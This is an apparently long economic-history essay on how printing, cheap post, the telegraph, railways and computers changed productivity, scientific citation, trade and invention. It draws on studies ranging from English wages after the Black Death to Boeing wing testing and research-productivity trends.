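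Nobody recorded England's national output at the time, so they worked out productivity from wages and population. When the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and a larger population means lower wages unless productivity rises. In the simplest version of the model,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly population pushes wages down. The Black Death killed much of the population in 1348 for reasons unrelated to technology. By comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, Bouscasse and colleagues get a value of 0.70 for α. If the population grows by 1% and productivity stays the same, wages therefore fall by 0.7%. If the population grows by 10% and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

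England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By the 1630s both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population rose together.

The growth figures of 2% and 5% come from a fuller model that includes capital and allows land to matter less once steam power spread. The simplest version gives 4% and 19%, so the estimated speed of growth depends a good deal on these additions. The starting date depends less on them. The most likely date is 1600 in both models, though the simplest version gives only a 60% chance that growth began before 1640.

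### A long lag or no effect

Bouscasse and colleagues list printing and the rise in literacy among the plausible causes of growth, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of independent farmers and the expansion of trade. Their results could mean that printing took more than a century to affect growth, or that it had no effect and something else happened around 1600.

Italy or Germany would be a better place than England to look for an early effect, because 56 Italian cities and 40 German ones had a press by 1500, compared with only three in England. A small effect could also have gone unnoticed, because the simplest version of the model is consistent with average growth of up to 2% per decade even before 1600, which is as fast as the fuller model's estimate for the next two centuries.

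But the same comparison suggests that printing alone was not enough. If it had been, we would expect sustained growth to have begun in Italy or Germany. Access to foreign books doesn't explain why it began in England instead, because other countries could import them too. DeLong (2026), in *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, describes printing as one of several forces that reinforced one another, including competition among Europe's divided elites and a craft tradition of making instruments.

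A long lag is plausible because several steps separated cheaper books from a more productive economy. People had to learn to read, scholars had to find and correct errors, and someone had to turn the results into techniques that workshops could use. In a doctoral thesis on early modern England, Koschnick finds that science and technology interacted more and more during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but that this made technology more innovative only at the end of the eighteenth.

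The evidence fits a lag better than no effect, because scientific activity responded early and one would expect it to affect the economy only after a delay. But the English figures alone are consistent with either explanation, and they can't show how much of the growth after 1600 was due to printing.

### Readers, craftsmen and money

If printing was slow to affect the economy, low literacy may be why, since a cheap book is no use to someone who can't read it. The timing fits, because literacy in England rose a great deal in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, shortly before and during the first period of growth.

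The best-known long-run literacy figures can't test this because they were derived from book production, so the two are bound to rise together. According to Baselight's summary of *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden calculated literacy from the number of books people bought and from book prices, assuming that a 1% fall in price raises demand by 1.4%.

Cheap books also made it easier to learn to read. Thomas Platter, born in Switzerland in 1499, wandered penniless as a boy and began his formal schooling at eighteen. He later worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer. At one of his schools, nobody had owned a printed book, so the teachers had to dictate each text before explaining it. Illiteracy was therefore a limit that printing itself helped to remove, though this took generations.

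Craft skill was harder to teach in print. A book could describe a machine, but a reader still needed practice to build one, and sometimes needed to work alongside someone who already knew how. James Watt faced the same difficulty with his steam engine in the 1770s. A merchant, by contrast, could learn to calculate interest entirely from a book, which may explain why printing seems to have helped merchants before manufacturers.

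A shortage of money and trained printers slowed the spread of the printing press. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and a printer had to buy paper long before he sold any books. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press. But both shortages had eased by the middle of the sixteenth century, so they can explain a delay of decades at most.

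### Censorship and monopoly

Regulation can't explain the slow start. Printing was a new trade outside the guilds' rules, and governments and the Church did little to control it in its first fifty years. Restrictions came in the sixteenth century, after pamphlets had helped spread the Reformation, and in parts of Catholic Europe they covered some scientific subjects.

Censorship may have hurt science in some places later on, but England's history suggests it was not the main limit on growth. From 1557 a royal charter gave the Stationers' Company of London control over nearly all English printing, and productivity began to rise about forty years later, while that control was still in force. Parliament let the licensing of books lapse in 1695. In the simplest version of the model by Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity growth rose only slightly, from 4.2% per decade between 1640 and 1680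 to 4.5% between 1680 and 1810.

Local monopolies had a clearer effect. Books were heavy, and damp could ruin them, so a city's readers depended largely on its own printers. In their LSE Business Review summary of *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered the market. Printers who couldn't compete on price alone also had a reason to look for new kinds of books.

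*New media, competition and growth* (Dittmar, 2015) uses the early deaths of printers to test whether competition helped cities grow or was simply stronger in cities that were already thriving. Its data cover more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities. A printer's death reduced the output of that printer's firm but made room for newcomers, and the city ended up with more competition and more books. Business manuals were more strongly linked with city growth than any other kind of book. This supports the explanation for the ports' success, but it also means that the early economic gains came mostly from spreading existing commercial knowledge, so they are weak evidence that printing made research faster.

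### The missing practice of experiment

Printing could only spread what someone had already written down, and in the fifteenth century much of that was wrong or untested. Universities taught mainly from authoritative texts. Early printers also favored such texts, and by 1472 Italian printers were in crisis because they had produced more classical and literary works than they could sell. More copies of an ancient book on anatomy didn't help a physician whose question required dissecting a body.

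Tycho's planetary tables show how the limit on astronomy shifted from access to books to observation. When books were scarce, an astronomer might never find out that two authorities disagreed. Once he could compare them, he needed better observations, which took instruments, money and decades of work. Anatomy changed in a similar way. After dissecting human bodies himself, Andreas Vesalius published a book in 1543 that listed errors in the work of Galen, the ancient authority on the subject.

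Printing also gave people more reason to do such work. The historian David Wootton, whom Dittmar quotes, compares the result to an arms race in which scholars kept bringing in new instruments, such as the telescope and the pendulum clock. Experiment is a good candidate for the main bottleneck in science, since the fields that advanced were often those in which people had begun to observe and measure for themselves. But the habit of experimenting was partly a change in thinking. Galen's readers could have looked for themselves much earlier, but it hadn't occurred to many of them that they should.

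### Cheaper science books in wartime America

A modern natural experiment shows what cheaper books can do when readers already have training and laboratories. During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' permission, and many became much cheaper. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser, 2018) compares these books with Swiss ones, which kept their copyright because Switzerland was neutral.

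Citations to the German books rose sharply, and each 10% fall in price was associated with a 43% increase. Libraries at less wealthy institutions bought the cheaper editions, and citations increased most in places that gained access to them. Biasi and Moser also found more new PhDs and patents that used knowledge from the books.

The 43% figure does not measure how much science sped up. A citation shows that a researcher used a book, and some researchers may have used a cheap German book in place of another that would have served nearly as well. The increase in patents is better evidence of new work. The figure also should not be applied to Gutenberg's time. The effect of the cheap reprints appeared within years, whereas the economic effects of printing may have taken more than a century. An American chemist in the 1940s could test an idea from a reprinted handbook in a laboratory that already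 existed, but few readers in 1500 had anything comparable.

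## Cheap post, the telegraph and the cost of sending messages

Researchers could read one another's finished work in books, but to ask a question about it or hear of results that nobody had printed yet, they had to travel or write a letter. In 1840 Britain made letters cheap, though they still moved no faster than a coach, train or ship. The electric telegraph made messages very fast, but they were expensive at first. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the line that opened between Baltimore and Washington in 1845 charged one cent for every four characters, so a page of 2,000 characters cost five dollars. In its first three months the line took in $194 and cost $1,859 to run.

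### The Penny Post

Before 1840 the British Post Office charged by distance and by the number of sheets, and the recipient usually paid. A single sheet cost 4 pence for up to 15 miles, 6 pence for 20 to 30 miles and 9 pence for 80 to 120 miles. These prices were partly a tax, because the Post Office had a monopoly and the government had repeatedly raised its rates to pay for the Napoleonic Wars. After a campaign by the reformer Rowland Hill, Parliament replaced these rates with a single price. From 10 January 1840, a letter of up to half an ounce cost a penny to send anywhere in the country.

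*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the price of sending a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh fell from 39½ pence to 2 pence, or from 10–20% of a professor's daily pay to 1% or less. People in Great Britain posted 73 million letters in 1839, 151 million in 1840 and 312 million in 1850.

Scientists also used cheap letters to organize experiments. John Henslow, a friend and mentor of Charles Darwin, sent out 100 copies of instructions for an agricultural experiment he wanted Suffolk farmers to try. He wrote in 1843 that the scheme depended entirely on the penny post. Cheaper messages could therefore speed up experiments as well as discussion, because many people could run a trial at the same time.

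To measure the effect on science, Hanlon and colleagues used the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, the leading scientific journal in Britain, which published 443 articles between 1830 and 1849. Authors at the time cited people rather than particular papers, so the researchers identified each cited scientist and found out where they lived. They then used maps of the post roads to calculate the old postage between each author's town and the cited scientist's.

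Because every pair of towns ended up with the same postage, it fell most for the pairs with the highest old charges. The study tests whether citations also increased more in those pairs. It allows for how much each town cited and was cited in each decade, and for permanent features of each pair, such as the distance between the towns. It would therefore count as an effect of the reform if scientists in Cambridge shifted towards citing people in towns that had been expensive to write to, but not if they simply published more in the 1840s. The study leaves out citations between Londoners, who could easily visit one another.

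Before the reform, pairs of towns with 10% higher postage between them had about 11% fewer citations. After 1840, this gap shrank by about 70%. In stricter comparisons that control for each pair's permanent features, citations rose by about 9% to 12% more where the old postage had been 10% higher.

This is good evidence that cheap letters changed whose work scientists knew and used. As with the cheap wartime reprints, it is weaker evidence that science sped up, since scientists may have cited distant colleagues instead of nearer ones. The journal published too few articles to test whether towns with a larger fall in postage produced more of them.

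Patents are a more direct measure of new work. Hanlon and colleagues calculated how much the reform improved each town's access to people elsewhere, giving more weight to large and nearby places. To estimate how strongly postage had discouraged letters, they used one week's mail to London in 1838 and compared towns just short of a distance where the price went up with towns just beyond it. A 10% higher price went with about 14% fewer letters, though this estimate is imprecise.

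Hanlon and colleagues then compared patents in the 1830s and 1840s across about 350 towns in England and Wales, excluding London. Towns where access improved by one standard deviation more than average seem to have gained 8% to 12% more patents. The paper reports 2.2% to 3.3%, which looks too low because estimates from its method, Poisson regression, should be read as proportional changes. The evidence for any effect is fairly weak, since the main estimates are significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Other ways of measuring access gave larger effects.

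The comparison also cannot show how much cheap post affected the country as a whole, since every town received it. Patents in these towns rose by roughly 80% between the two decades, but railways were spreading at the same time and court decisions had made patents more attractive.

### Faster news and the cotton trade

The Atlantic cotton trade clearly shows how much the telegraph sped up news. Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, so they had to guess what British mills would pay when the cotton arrived. Their latest news from Liverpool was about ten days old on average, because it came by steamship. After a lasting telegraph cable opened on 28 July 1866, the news was usually about a day old.

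Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, compared daily cotton prices in the year before the cable and the year after. The average gap between Liverpool and New York prices fell by 35%, and its variance fell by 93%. Average daily exports rose from 460 to 632 bales.

The American Civil War had ended only three months before this period began, so a recovery in the cotton supply might have explained some of the change. But the result was almost the same when Steinwender allowed for the amount of cotton reaching New York. As a second test, she used the weather, which affected how quickly ships crossed. Even before the cable, the price gap varied less when a fast ship had brought recent news. After the cable opened, temporary breakdowns made the gap more variable again.

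Steinwender estimates the gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of this came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from extra trade. The cotton still crossed the ocean by ship, but merchants made better decisions about how much to send.

### What a telegram could describe

Some goods gained much more than others from fast messages. In *Spinning the Web*, Juhász and Steinwender (2018) studied British exports of cotton goods to 72 countries between 1845 and 1880. They used *Lloyd's List*, a London paper that printed ship movements in foreign ports and their dates, to measure how quickly news travelled.

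Important trading partners might have received cables sooner, which would make the telegraph look more useful than it was. Juhász and Steinwender therefore used the ruggedness of the seabed to predict when each country would be connected. A rugged seabed delayed cables but had little to do with the demand for cotton.

| Product | How a buyer could describe it | Rise in imports when communication time fell by 1% | Rise in imports from an average telegraph connection |
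|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn | A standard number for its fineness | 0.27% | 10.6% |
| Plain cloth | Its measurements, weave and type of yarn | 0.13% | 5.0% |
| Finished cloth | A sample of the dyed, printed or embroidered fabric | 0.03% (may be chance) | 1.2% (may be chance) |

A merchant could order yarn by telegraph with a single number. Plain cloth took more words, but a code book for the textile trade had phrases for changing the weave and a table of measurements. The book had no instructions for the pattern on finished cloth. Merchants could agree a price by telegraph, but they still had to see a sample of the fabric, which came by ship.

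Yarn might have responded more strongly than the other products to anything that made trade easier, not just to faster messages. To check, Juhász and Steinwender estimated the effect of faster mail, which also carried samples. If anything, faster mail helped finished cloth most, not yarn, though none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. The telegraph's benefits are also less certain when measured in money than in quantity, because the value of imports didn't clearly rise for any of the three products.

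Yarn imports grew for about ten years after a country joined the telegraph network and then began to fall, probably because countries had started to spin their own yarn. Countries that joined earlier had built up more mechanised spinning by 1880 and bought more British machinery in the long run. In Bombay, between 28% and 46% of cotton-mill managers were also merchants, who had learned about production and local demand by importing yarn. The telegraph helped an existing technology to spread, but people still had to gain experience, ship the machines and build the mills.

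### The Atlantic cable

The Atlantic cable was a research project as well as a tool for communication, and it took nearly ten years of attempts. Theory was not the first thing to run short. In 1854 William Thomson, a Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, worked out in letters to the Cambridge mathematician George Stokes why signals blur in long underwater cables. The copper resists the current, and the cable also stores electric charge, which takes time to build up and drain away. Both effects grow with length, so

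delay ∝ resistance per mile × capacitance per mile × length²

where capacitance is the amount of charge the cable stores at a given voltage. A cable twice as long would therefore be four times as slow. A thicker copper core reduces the resistance, and thicker insulation reduces the capacitance.

Kelvin published the theory in 1855, a year before investors formed the Atlantic Telegraph Company. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected it based on his own experiments, and the company chose a cable with a thin core. The first cable snapped during laying in 1857. A second attempt connected both shores in 1858, but Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took about 16 hours to send. Whitehouse tried to force signals through with around 2,000 volts, which probably worsened existing faults in the insulation, and the cable failed after about three weeks. Better thinking could have saved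 the most time at this stage, mainly by helping the company judge that Kelvin's existing theory was correct.

After that failure, the government and the company held a joint inquiry, which reported in 1861 and called for much more careful design and testing. Kelvin had already found that wires sold as the same copper conducted electricity very differently, so engineers had to measure the conductivity of the copper they used. The 1865 cable contained nearly three times as much copper per mile as the first cables.

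The seabed also caused trouble. A cable hanging between two underwater peaks could break, so engineers had to lay extra length to let it follow the ground. But as Juhász and Steinwender explain, nobody could map the bottom in detail. Even in 1866, after the cable had succeeded, the *New York Times* described a gentle plateau between Ireland and Newfoundland. Modern measurements show steep drops near both coasts and rough ground in between. Reasoning could not have produced an accurate map without better ways to measure depth.

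After the inquiry, the main obstacle to another attempt was money. The 1858 failure had frightened investors, and the American Civil War made it harder to raise funds in the United States. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the project, didn't have enough until 1864. The delay was partly a result of the earlier mistakes, since a working cable in 1858 would have made it much easier to find investors.

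In 1865 the *Great Eastern*, the only ship big enough to carry the whole cable, had laid about 1,200 miles when the crew found a fault. The cable broke as they hauled it in. They hooked the lost end several times, but their lifting gear wasn't strong enough to raise it. Expeditions sailed in summer, so they had to wait a year to try again, as they had after the break in 1857. In 1866 they laid a new cable, then recovered the old one and completed it too.

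Once engineers had a working method, it spread quickly. According to OpenStax's *Inventors of the Age*, the world's undersea network exceeded 100,000 miles within twenty years of the 1858 cable. The ruggedness of the seabed also became less useful for predicting when a country would be connected, which suggests that practice had made difficult routes easier.

### Whether the telegraph sped up invention

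Little direct evidence shows that faster messages led to faster invention. The Penny Post study stops in 1849, before the British public made much use of the telegraph, and the cotton studies measure trade and the spread of existing machines.

The best evidence on inventors concerns their training. *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?*, by the economic historian Ross Thomson, follows 250 American telegraph inventors through the 5,300 patents they received between 1836 and 1929. Thomson argues that the industry's people, practical knowledge and networks were essential to later electrical inventions. If so, the telegraph helped invention by letting people make a living from working with electricity, whether or not inventors sent telegrams. But the study can't show what these inventors would have done without the industry, and some might have gone into electrical work anyway.

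Practical experience had limits, and science solved problems that telegraph operators and inventors could not. Thomson also studied 212 major electrical inventors and found that they increasingly learned through formal education, scientific societies and publications.

Speed may have mattered less to inventors than to cotton merchants, because a cotton price is out of date within days but a scientific result can stay useful for years. Suppose an inventor spends two years on a project and waits two days for each of ten replies from a colleague. If every reply came instantly, the project would end at most 20 days sooner, shortening it by about 3%. Cheap post could help the inventor more by making it affordable to write to ten colleagues instead of one. A telegram was also a poor way to send a drawing, and it could not let anyone handle a prototype.

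### Railways and meeting in person

Railways reduced the cost of meeting in person, and their effect on invention is better documented. Sweden is a useful case because the state planned the main lines as short routes between Stockholm and other major cities. Many places in between got a railway because they happened to lie on the way. *Making a Market* (Andersson, Berger and Prawitz, 2020) calculates the cheapest routes across the terrain and uses them to predict which of about 2,400 municipalities would be connected.

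Patenting rose after a railway arrived. More people became inventors, and independent inventors produced more patents each. They also began to invent for industries that didn't exist in their own area and to sell patents to firms elsewhere. Sales to other places rose only if those places were also on the railway.

Before this, inventors and buyers had trouble finding each other. In 1886 the Association of Swedish Inventors complained that the two met "merely by chance". A sale could bring in far more than the 50 kronor it cost to apply for a patent. That same year AB Separator, now Alfa Laval, paid the mechanic Carl August Johansson and his partners 21,000 kronor for five patents. The railways therefore seem to have eased a coordination problem, since many inventors had ideas but no way to bring them to market.

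Railways also helped people invent together. Swedish inventors received about 60 joint patents in the 1860s and more than 1,000 in the first decade of the twentieth century. *Collaboration and Connectivity* (Berger and Prawitz, 2023) finds that joint patents increased after a municipality gained a railway, even relative to its number of inventors, so the increase is unlikely to have come only from inventors moving to connected municipalities. In rural areas many of the new partners lived far away, while inventors in towns mostly found more partners locally.

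These studies can't fully separate the effect of conversation from the other effects of railways. Trains carried letters and goods as well as people, and access to a larger market gives inventors more reason to invent. Meeting in person isn't always necessary either, since electronic networks between universities later increased collaboration without transporting anyone. But a larger market alone would not explain why the new long-distance partnerships formed only where both places had a railway.

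## Computers and the cost of calculation

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person, employed by an observatory, insurer or army to work through long calculations by hand or with an adding machine. Electronic computers took over this work completely and then became far better at it than people had ever been. The computer is the closest precedent for automated reasoning, because printing, post and the telegraph mostly helped people share existing ideas.

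Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of calculation from 1850 to 2006. He measured computing speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Calculation became about 7 trillion times cheaper relative to other prices and about 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. By 2006, arithmetic that would have taken a clerk a million years cost about a tenth of a second's pay. By comparison, the price of a book relative to wages fell to about a thirtieth of its initial level in the first century and a half of printing.

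Almost all of this improvement came after about 1944. Until then calculation had improved by around 3% a year, which was probably close to the average for the whole economy. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, and the operator took 120. The price of calculation then fell by about 31% a year until 1980 and by almost half every year after that. Nordhaus warns that his figures for early machines may contain large errors, and he leaves out the cost of software, but even a tenfold error would be small compared with a fall of several trillionfold.

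### Computers in the productivity statistics

By 1980 calculation was about 400,000 times cheaper than in 1945, yet the American economy was growing more slowly than in the 1950s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists still call this mismatch Solow's paradox.

A few years later, growth in US output per hour rose from the roughly 1.5% a year seen since the mid-1970s to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) cites a review of the evidence that credits computing and communications with a major role in the speedup. Computer makers became more productive, and other industries bought more of their equipment as it got cheaper. Earlier studies cited in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge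 and Manso, 2022) attribute nearly all of the late-1990s growth in total factor productivity to information technology.

After 2004, growth in output per hour fell back to about its old rate. This may simply be because the boost from a new technology usually fades once most firms have it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb to illustrate this pattern.

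Coyle and Hampton used processor prices and benchmark scores to test another possible explanation for the slowdown in productivity growth, that computers were improving more slowly. They found that the cost of computation kept falling at about its old rate until the mid-2010s, a decade after productivity growth had slowed. They conclude that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint", and that firms lack the complementary investment and new ways of organising work that computers require. Factories also needed time to reorganise around electric motors. Europe's experience fits this explanation, since European firms could buy the same computing equipment but generally gained less from it.

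The timing is less clear for some kinds of work. Around 2004, heat and power consumption stopped manufacturers from making chips run much faster, so they began to put several processors on each chip. The number of tasks a chip could finish in an hour kept rising at its old pace until about 2015, but the time it needed for a single task fell more slowly from about 2005. Programs that couldn't divide their work between processors therefore did see their gains slow at about the right time, as Amdahl would have predicted.

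Over a longer period, even the boom of the 1990s is hard to see. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) shows that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. He suggests that growth might have slowed without them.

Computers make up a small share of the economy, which helps explain why such a large fall in their price can have such a small effect. In Charles Jones's data, information technology accounts for only about 3% to 4.5% of US value added, because the price of computing has fallen almost as fast as its use has grown. Economists usually estimate an input's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of income by its growth rate. If computers earn 4% of income and firms use 25% more computing every year, that adds one percentage point to annual growth. One point is a large part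 of 2% growth, but it is very small compared with the improvement in computers.

### Particle physics

National figures can't show which research steps computers sped up, but the steps in particle physics are distinct enough to tell. Physicists collide particles at high energy and search the debris for signs of new particles or forces. Their most powerful machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva.

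Before physicists look at the debris from a particle collider, they calculate how often each kind of collision should happen if current theory is correct. Computers already do most of these calculations, according to *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons. The answers are all approximations, and physicists need them only to compare with the collider's results. If the two disagree, the theory may be wrong. Physicists would therefore still need to run the collider even if their calculations were perfect.

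Computers also took over much of the work of examining experimental data. In the 1950s and 1960s, laboratories photographed particle tracks and employed people to inspect the pictures by eye. The LHC's beams cross up to 40 million times a second, and an experiment can keep the data from only a few thousand of those crossings, so electronics and software must select them within a fraction of a second. Physics World's *AI's black box problem* describes neural networks that compress the data, speed up simulations and pick out unusual collisions. People inspecting photographs could not have done this, however many were employed, so computers made a new kind of experiment possible, which is a larger benefit than doing the old kind faster.

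People then had new work to do. Physicists have to write the rules for which collisions to keep before anyone knows what a new particle will look like, and a bad rule discards the evidence permanently. They also have to simulate the detector, check the simulation against the real detector, and rule out faults that could pass for a discovery. In Physics World's *How AI can help and hopefully not hinder physics*, a physicist recalls days spent "laboriously sifting through data" at Fermilab in the early 2000s, decades after computers had taken over the arithmetic. The two teams that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 each had about 3,000 scientists.

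The accelerator's energy still limits how heavy a particle it can create, and the number of collisions limits how precisely physicists can measure. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many collisions. Better software cannot find a particle that the collider has too little energy to make, but it can partly make up for a shortage of collisions. If it recognises twice as many of the genuine events without letting in a larger share of false ones, physicists gain about as much as they would from running the machine for twice as long.

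Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before its discovery. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and recorded its first collisions in 2009. By Nordhaus's figures, calculation became more than a thousand times cheaper between 1994 and 2006, but the builders still had to finance, manufacture and install 27 kilometres of machinery. Capital and experiment were therefore the bottlenecks, although physicists could not have made the discovery without cheap computing.

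### Aircraft design

An aircraft designer can study a wing by putting a model in a wind tunnel or by calculating how air would flow around it. In the second method, called computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a program divides the air around the wing into small cells and uses the equations of fluid motion to work out the flow through each one. CFD let designers reject weak designs without building models of them.

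*Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a presentation by a Boeing chief engineer, gives the number of wings Boeing tested for successive airliners. The table lists some of these figures alongside the time from each aircraft's commercial launch to its first passenger service.

| Aircraft | Wings tested in wind tunnels | Launch | First service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | 77, including those for the 757 | 1978 | 1982 | 4 |
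| 777 | 18 | 1990 | 1995 | 5 |
| 787 | 11 | 2004 | 2011 | 7 |

Boeing's counts of the wings it tested vary a little. Boeing (2003) reported more than 50 for the 767 alone, and Boeing (2004) reported as many as 60 in the past, compared with fewer than a dozen for the 787. By any of these counts, CFD replaced most of the physical tests of wing shapes, yet development took longer.

One reason is that Boeing used CFD to design better wings. According to Ball's presentation, the 777's wing is faster and 21% thicker than 757 and 767 technology allowed. A thicker wing can be lighter for the same strength. Gustafson's team at Sandia had made a similar choice when they used their extra processors to solve larger problems.

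Wind tunnels also remained busy. Boeing planned more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time for the 787, because engineers still had to measure the chosen design at many speeds and angles, with its flaps in different positions. Edward Kraft, in *After 40 Years Why Hasn’t the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (2010), reports that average tunnel hours per aircraft had kept growing for 30 years, although the tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. Computers caused some of the extra testing, because modern military aircraft rely on computerised controls. These need accurate data for every condition in which the aircraft might fly, and CFD could not yet supply data that good.

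Kraft worked for the US Air Force's main wind-tunnel centre, which had a stake in the answer, but his explanation doesn't depend on tunnels being irreplaceable. He calculated that eliminating them would save only a fraction of a percent of a programme's cost. Problems discovered late caused much larger delays. Flight tests of a new military aircraft revealed ten structural flaws on average, even after extensive simulation and ground testing, and fixing a serious one could cost $1 billion and take a year or more. Simulations in 2010 also couldn't show whether an engine would survive a bird strike or run reliably for hundreds of hours.

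Kraft thought organisation mattered as well. He considered commercial aircraft one of the few areas where CFD had worked well, because one company controlled the whole design process and could learn from one aircraft to the next. On military projects, manufacturers kept their programs and data to themselves. Engineers also had less practice than before, since those who started after the Second World War worked on 6 to 12 new aircraft in a career, while those starting in 2010 could expect one or two. He cited an MIT study which found that designers in the 1970s controlled an aircraft's weight better than designers in the 1990s, despite much weaker computers.

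Computers did speed up other parts of the job. Boeing designed the 777 on screen instead of building full-size mock-ups. The case study *Boeing 777* reports 600 requests for engineering changes, compared with 6,000 under the methods used for the 757 and 767, and each request took half as long to handle. But the company still had to build the aircraft, fly it and satisfy regulators. In 2008 Ball still listed certification by simulation as something for "tomorrow". The 787 was more than three years late, largely because of trouble with suppliers and assembly that better airflow calculations could not have prevented.

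### Ten times the computing for each small gain

In other fields, better calculation improves the result directly. A weather forecast, for example, is a calculation based on measurements. The telegraph made the first weather maps possible by bringing together observations from distant places, but people could not do the arithmetic for a numerical forecast nearly fast enough by hand. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that even the earliest models would have needed 204,800 people to calculate by hand.

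Thompson and colleagues compared performance with computing power in weather forecasting and four other fields. The table's last column gives the share of the variation in performance that computing power accounts for statistically.

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing power | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | Average error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
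| Chess programs | 242 points on the Elo scale of playing strength | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each case, every tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount. The average error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or a third of a degree for each tenfold increase. The full improvement therefore took about 300 million times as much computing power, and it was steady only because computers improved exponentially.

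Finer detail takes much more computing, which is one reason the returns fall so quickly. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in every direction means eight times as many. Forecasters also run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions, because a small error in today's weather can grow into a large one within days. This can multiply the computing needed by another 50 to 100.

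Computing power may deserve less of the credit than the last column suggests. Satellites, weather stations and forecasting methods improved over the same decades, and correlation alone can't separate their effects from those of computing. Thompson and colleagues reply that forecasters test the effect of computing directly, by giving a model more computing time and checking whether its forecast improves. These tests show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the progress. Methods clearly mattered in chess, where a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. The protein result rests on only five data points, two of them from versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also used new methods.

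The gains also look smaller on some scales than on others. A chess program with ten times the computing power gains 242 Elo points, so it should score about 80% of the points against the same program without the extra power. For a tournament player, that is a huge improvement. Whether improving a forecast by a third of a degree is worth ten times the computing depends on what people use the forecast for, which the data don't show.

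### Whether ideas became harder to find

Computers may also have helped research a great deal while something else made it harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is the best-known evidence for this. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They measure progress as percentage growth, so if ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth.

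The research effort needed to keep up with Moore's Law rose 18-fold, which means that research productivity for computer chips fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half roughly every ten years, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

Crops show a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen fairly steadily since the 1960s, but research on improving corn and soybean seed grew more than twentyfold. In medicine, the number of new drugs per unit of research effort fell by a factor of about five between 1970 and 2015. For cancer, the years of life saved per scientific publication hardly fell, but the years saved per clinical trial fell by several percent a year. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, says the paper is famous because such different fields show the same trend.

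Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. It counts going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 the same as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so even with 18 times the research effort, each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per year. Measured that way, research productivity rose enormously. Percentages are still better for explaining economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages, but they don't show that chip researchers were achieving less in any everyday sense.

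Measuring a single outcome can also miss other goals researchers were working toward. Chip companies tried to reduce power consumption as well as size, and crop scientists bred for resistance to pests as well as for yield. The measure of effort starts from total spending, so a laboratory that buys a computer appears to have hired more researchers.

The most important difficulty is that a bottleneck would produce much the same figures as ideas getting harder to find. Suppose plant breeders can test a new variety only once a year, after the harvest. If a company hires twenty times as many breeders, they may design better varieties and test more of them, but they still have to wait for the crop to grow. Yield growth may barely change, in which case research productivity would fall to about a twentieth even though ideas are no harder to find. Telling the two explanations apart would require a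 field where research effort stayed constant. Research productivity there should fall if ideas were getting harder to find, but hold steady if a bottleneck were the only cause. Research effort grew in nearly all the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, so their data offer little chance to make this comparison.

### How falling productivity can hide a benefit

Measured research productivity combines the effect of better tools with the effect of harder problems:

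annual change in research productivity = gain from tools − rise in difficulty

Suppose computers raised chip researchers' productivity by 3% a year. Since their measured productivity fell by 6.8% a year, their work must have become 9.8% harder each year. Without computers, keeping up with Moore's Law until 2014 would then have taken nearly 70 times as many researchers as in 1971, instead of 18 times. Computers would have saved most of the work, although the published figures show only a decline in productivity.

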